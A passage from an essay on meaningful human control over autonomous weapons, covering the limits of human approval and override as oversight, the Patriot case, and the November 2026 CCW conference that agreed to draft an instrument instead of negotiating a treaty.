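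They can also reply that human approval is often a formality. Fraunhofer VVS concedes that saying yes or no to an AI's proposal isn't effective control, which requires someone who understands the whole situation and can judge it. This is a good argument against relying on a button, and equally against treating a working override as proof of control. Experience with existing systems isn't proof either. The FCAS Forum minutes cite Patriot as having used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions, which is hard to reconcile with the friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003.

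ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which seems right. Once the aircraft have left, nobody can exercise judgement without a working override, and even with one, a person needs time, information and a willingness to say no. Even Koch, who is comfortable with rule-based automation, asks projects to analyse personal accountability alongside technical controllability.

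The law has not resolved the dispute. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't appear in the Geneva Conventions, and governments disagree about what existing law demands, although Sofia and colleagues write that international humanitarian law requires such control over the use of force. Governments could have agreed on new rules at the Seventh Review Conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying the Guardian. But the conference decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*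 (2026). The United States also opposed binding rules.

Early on 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts has two years to draft it and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier.

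Developers therefore have no new international requirement for an override, and may not have one before 2028. The existing laws of war still apply, and under them states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. An assurance case should list the legal rules it assumes, just as it lists the software version. If the experts agree on a protocol that requires human approval of each target, the developer can then trace which claims it affects, as they would if the system got a new radio.
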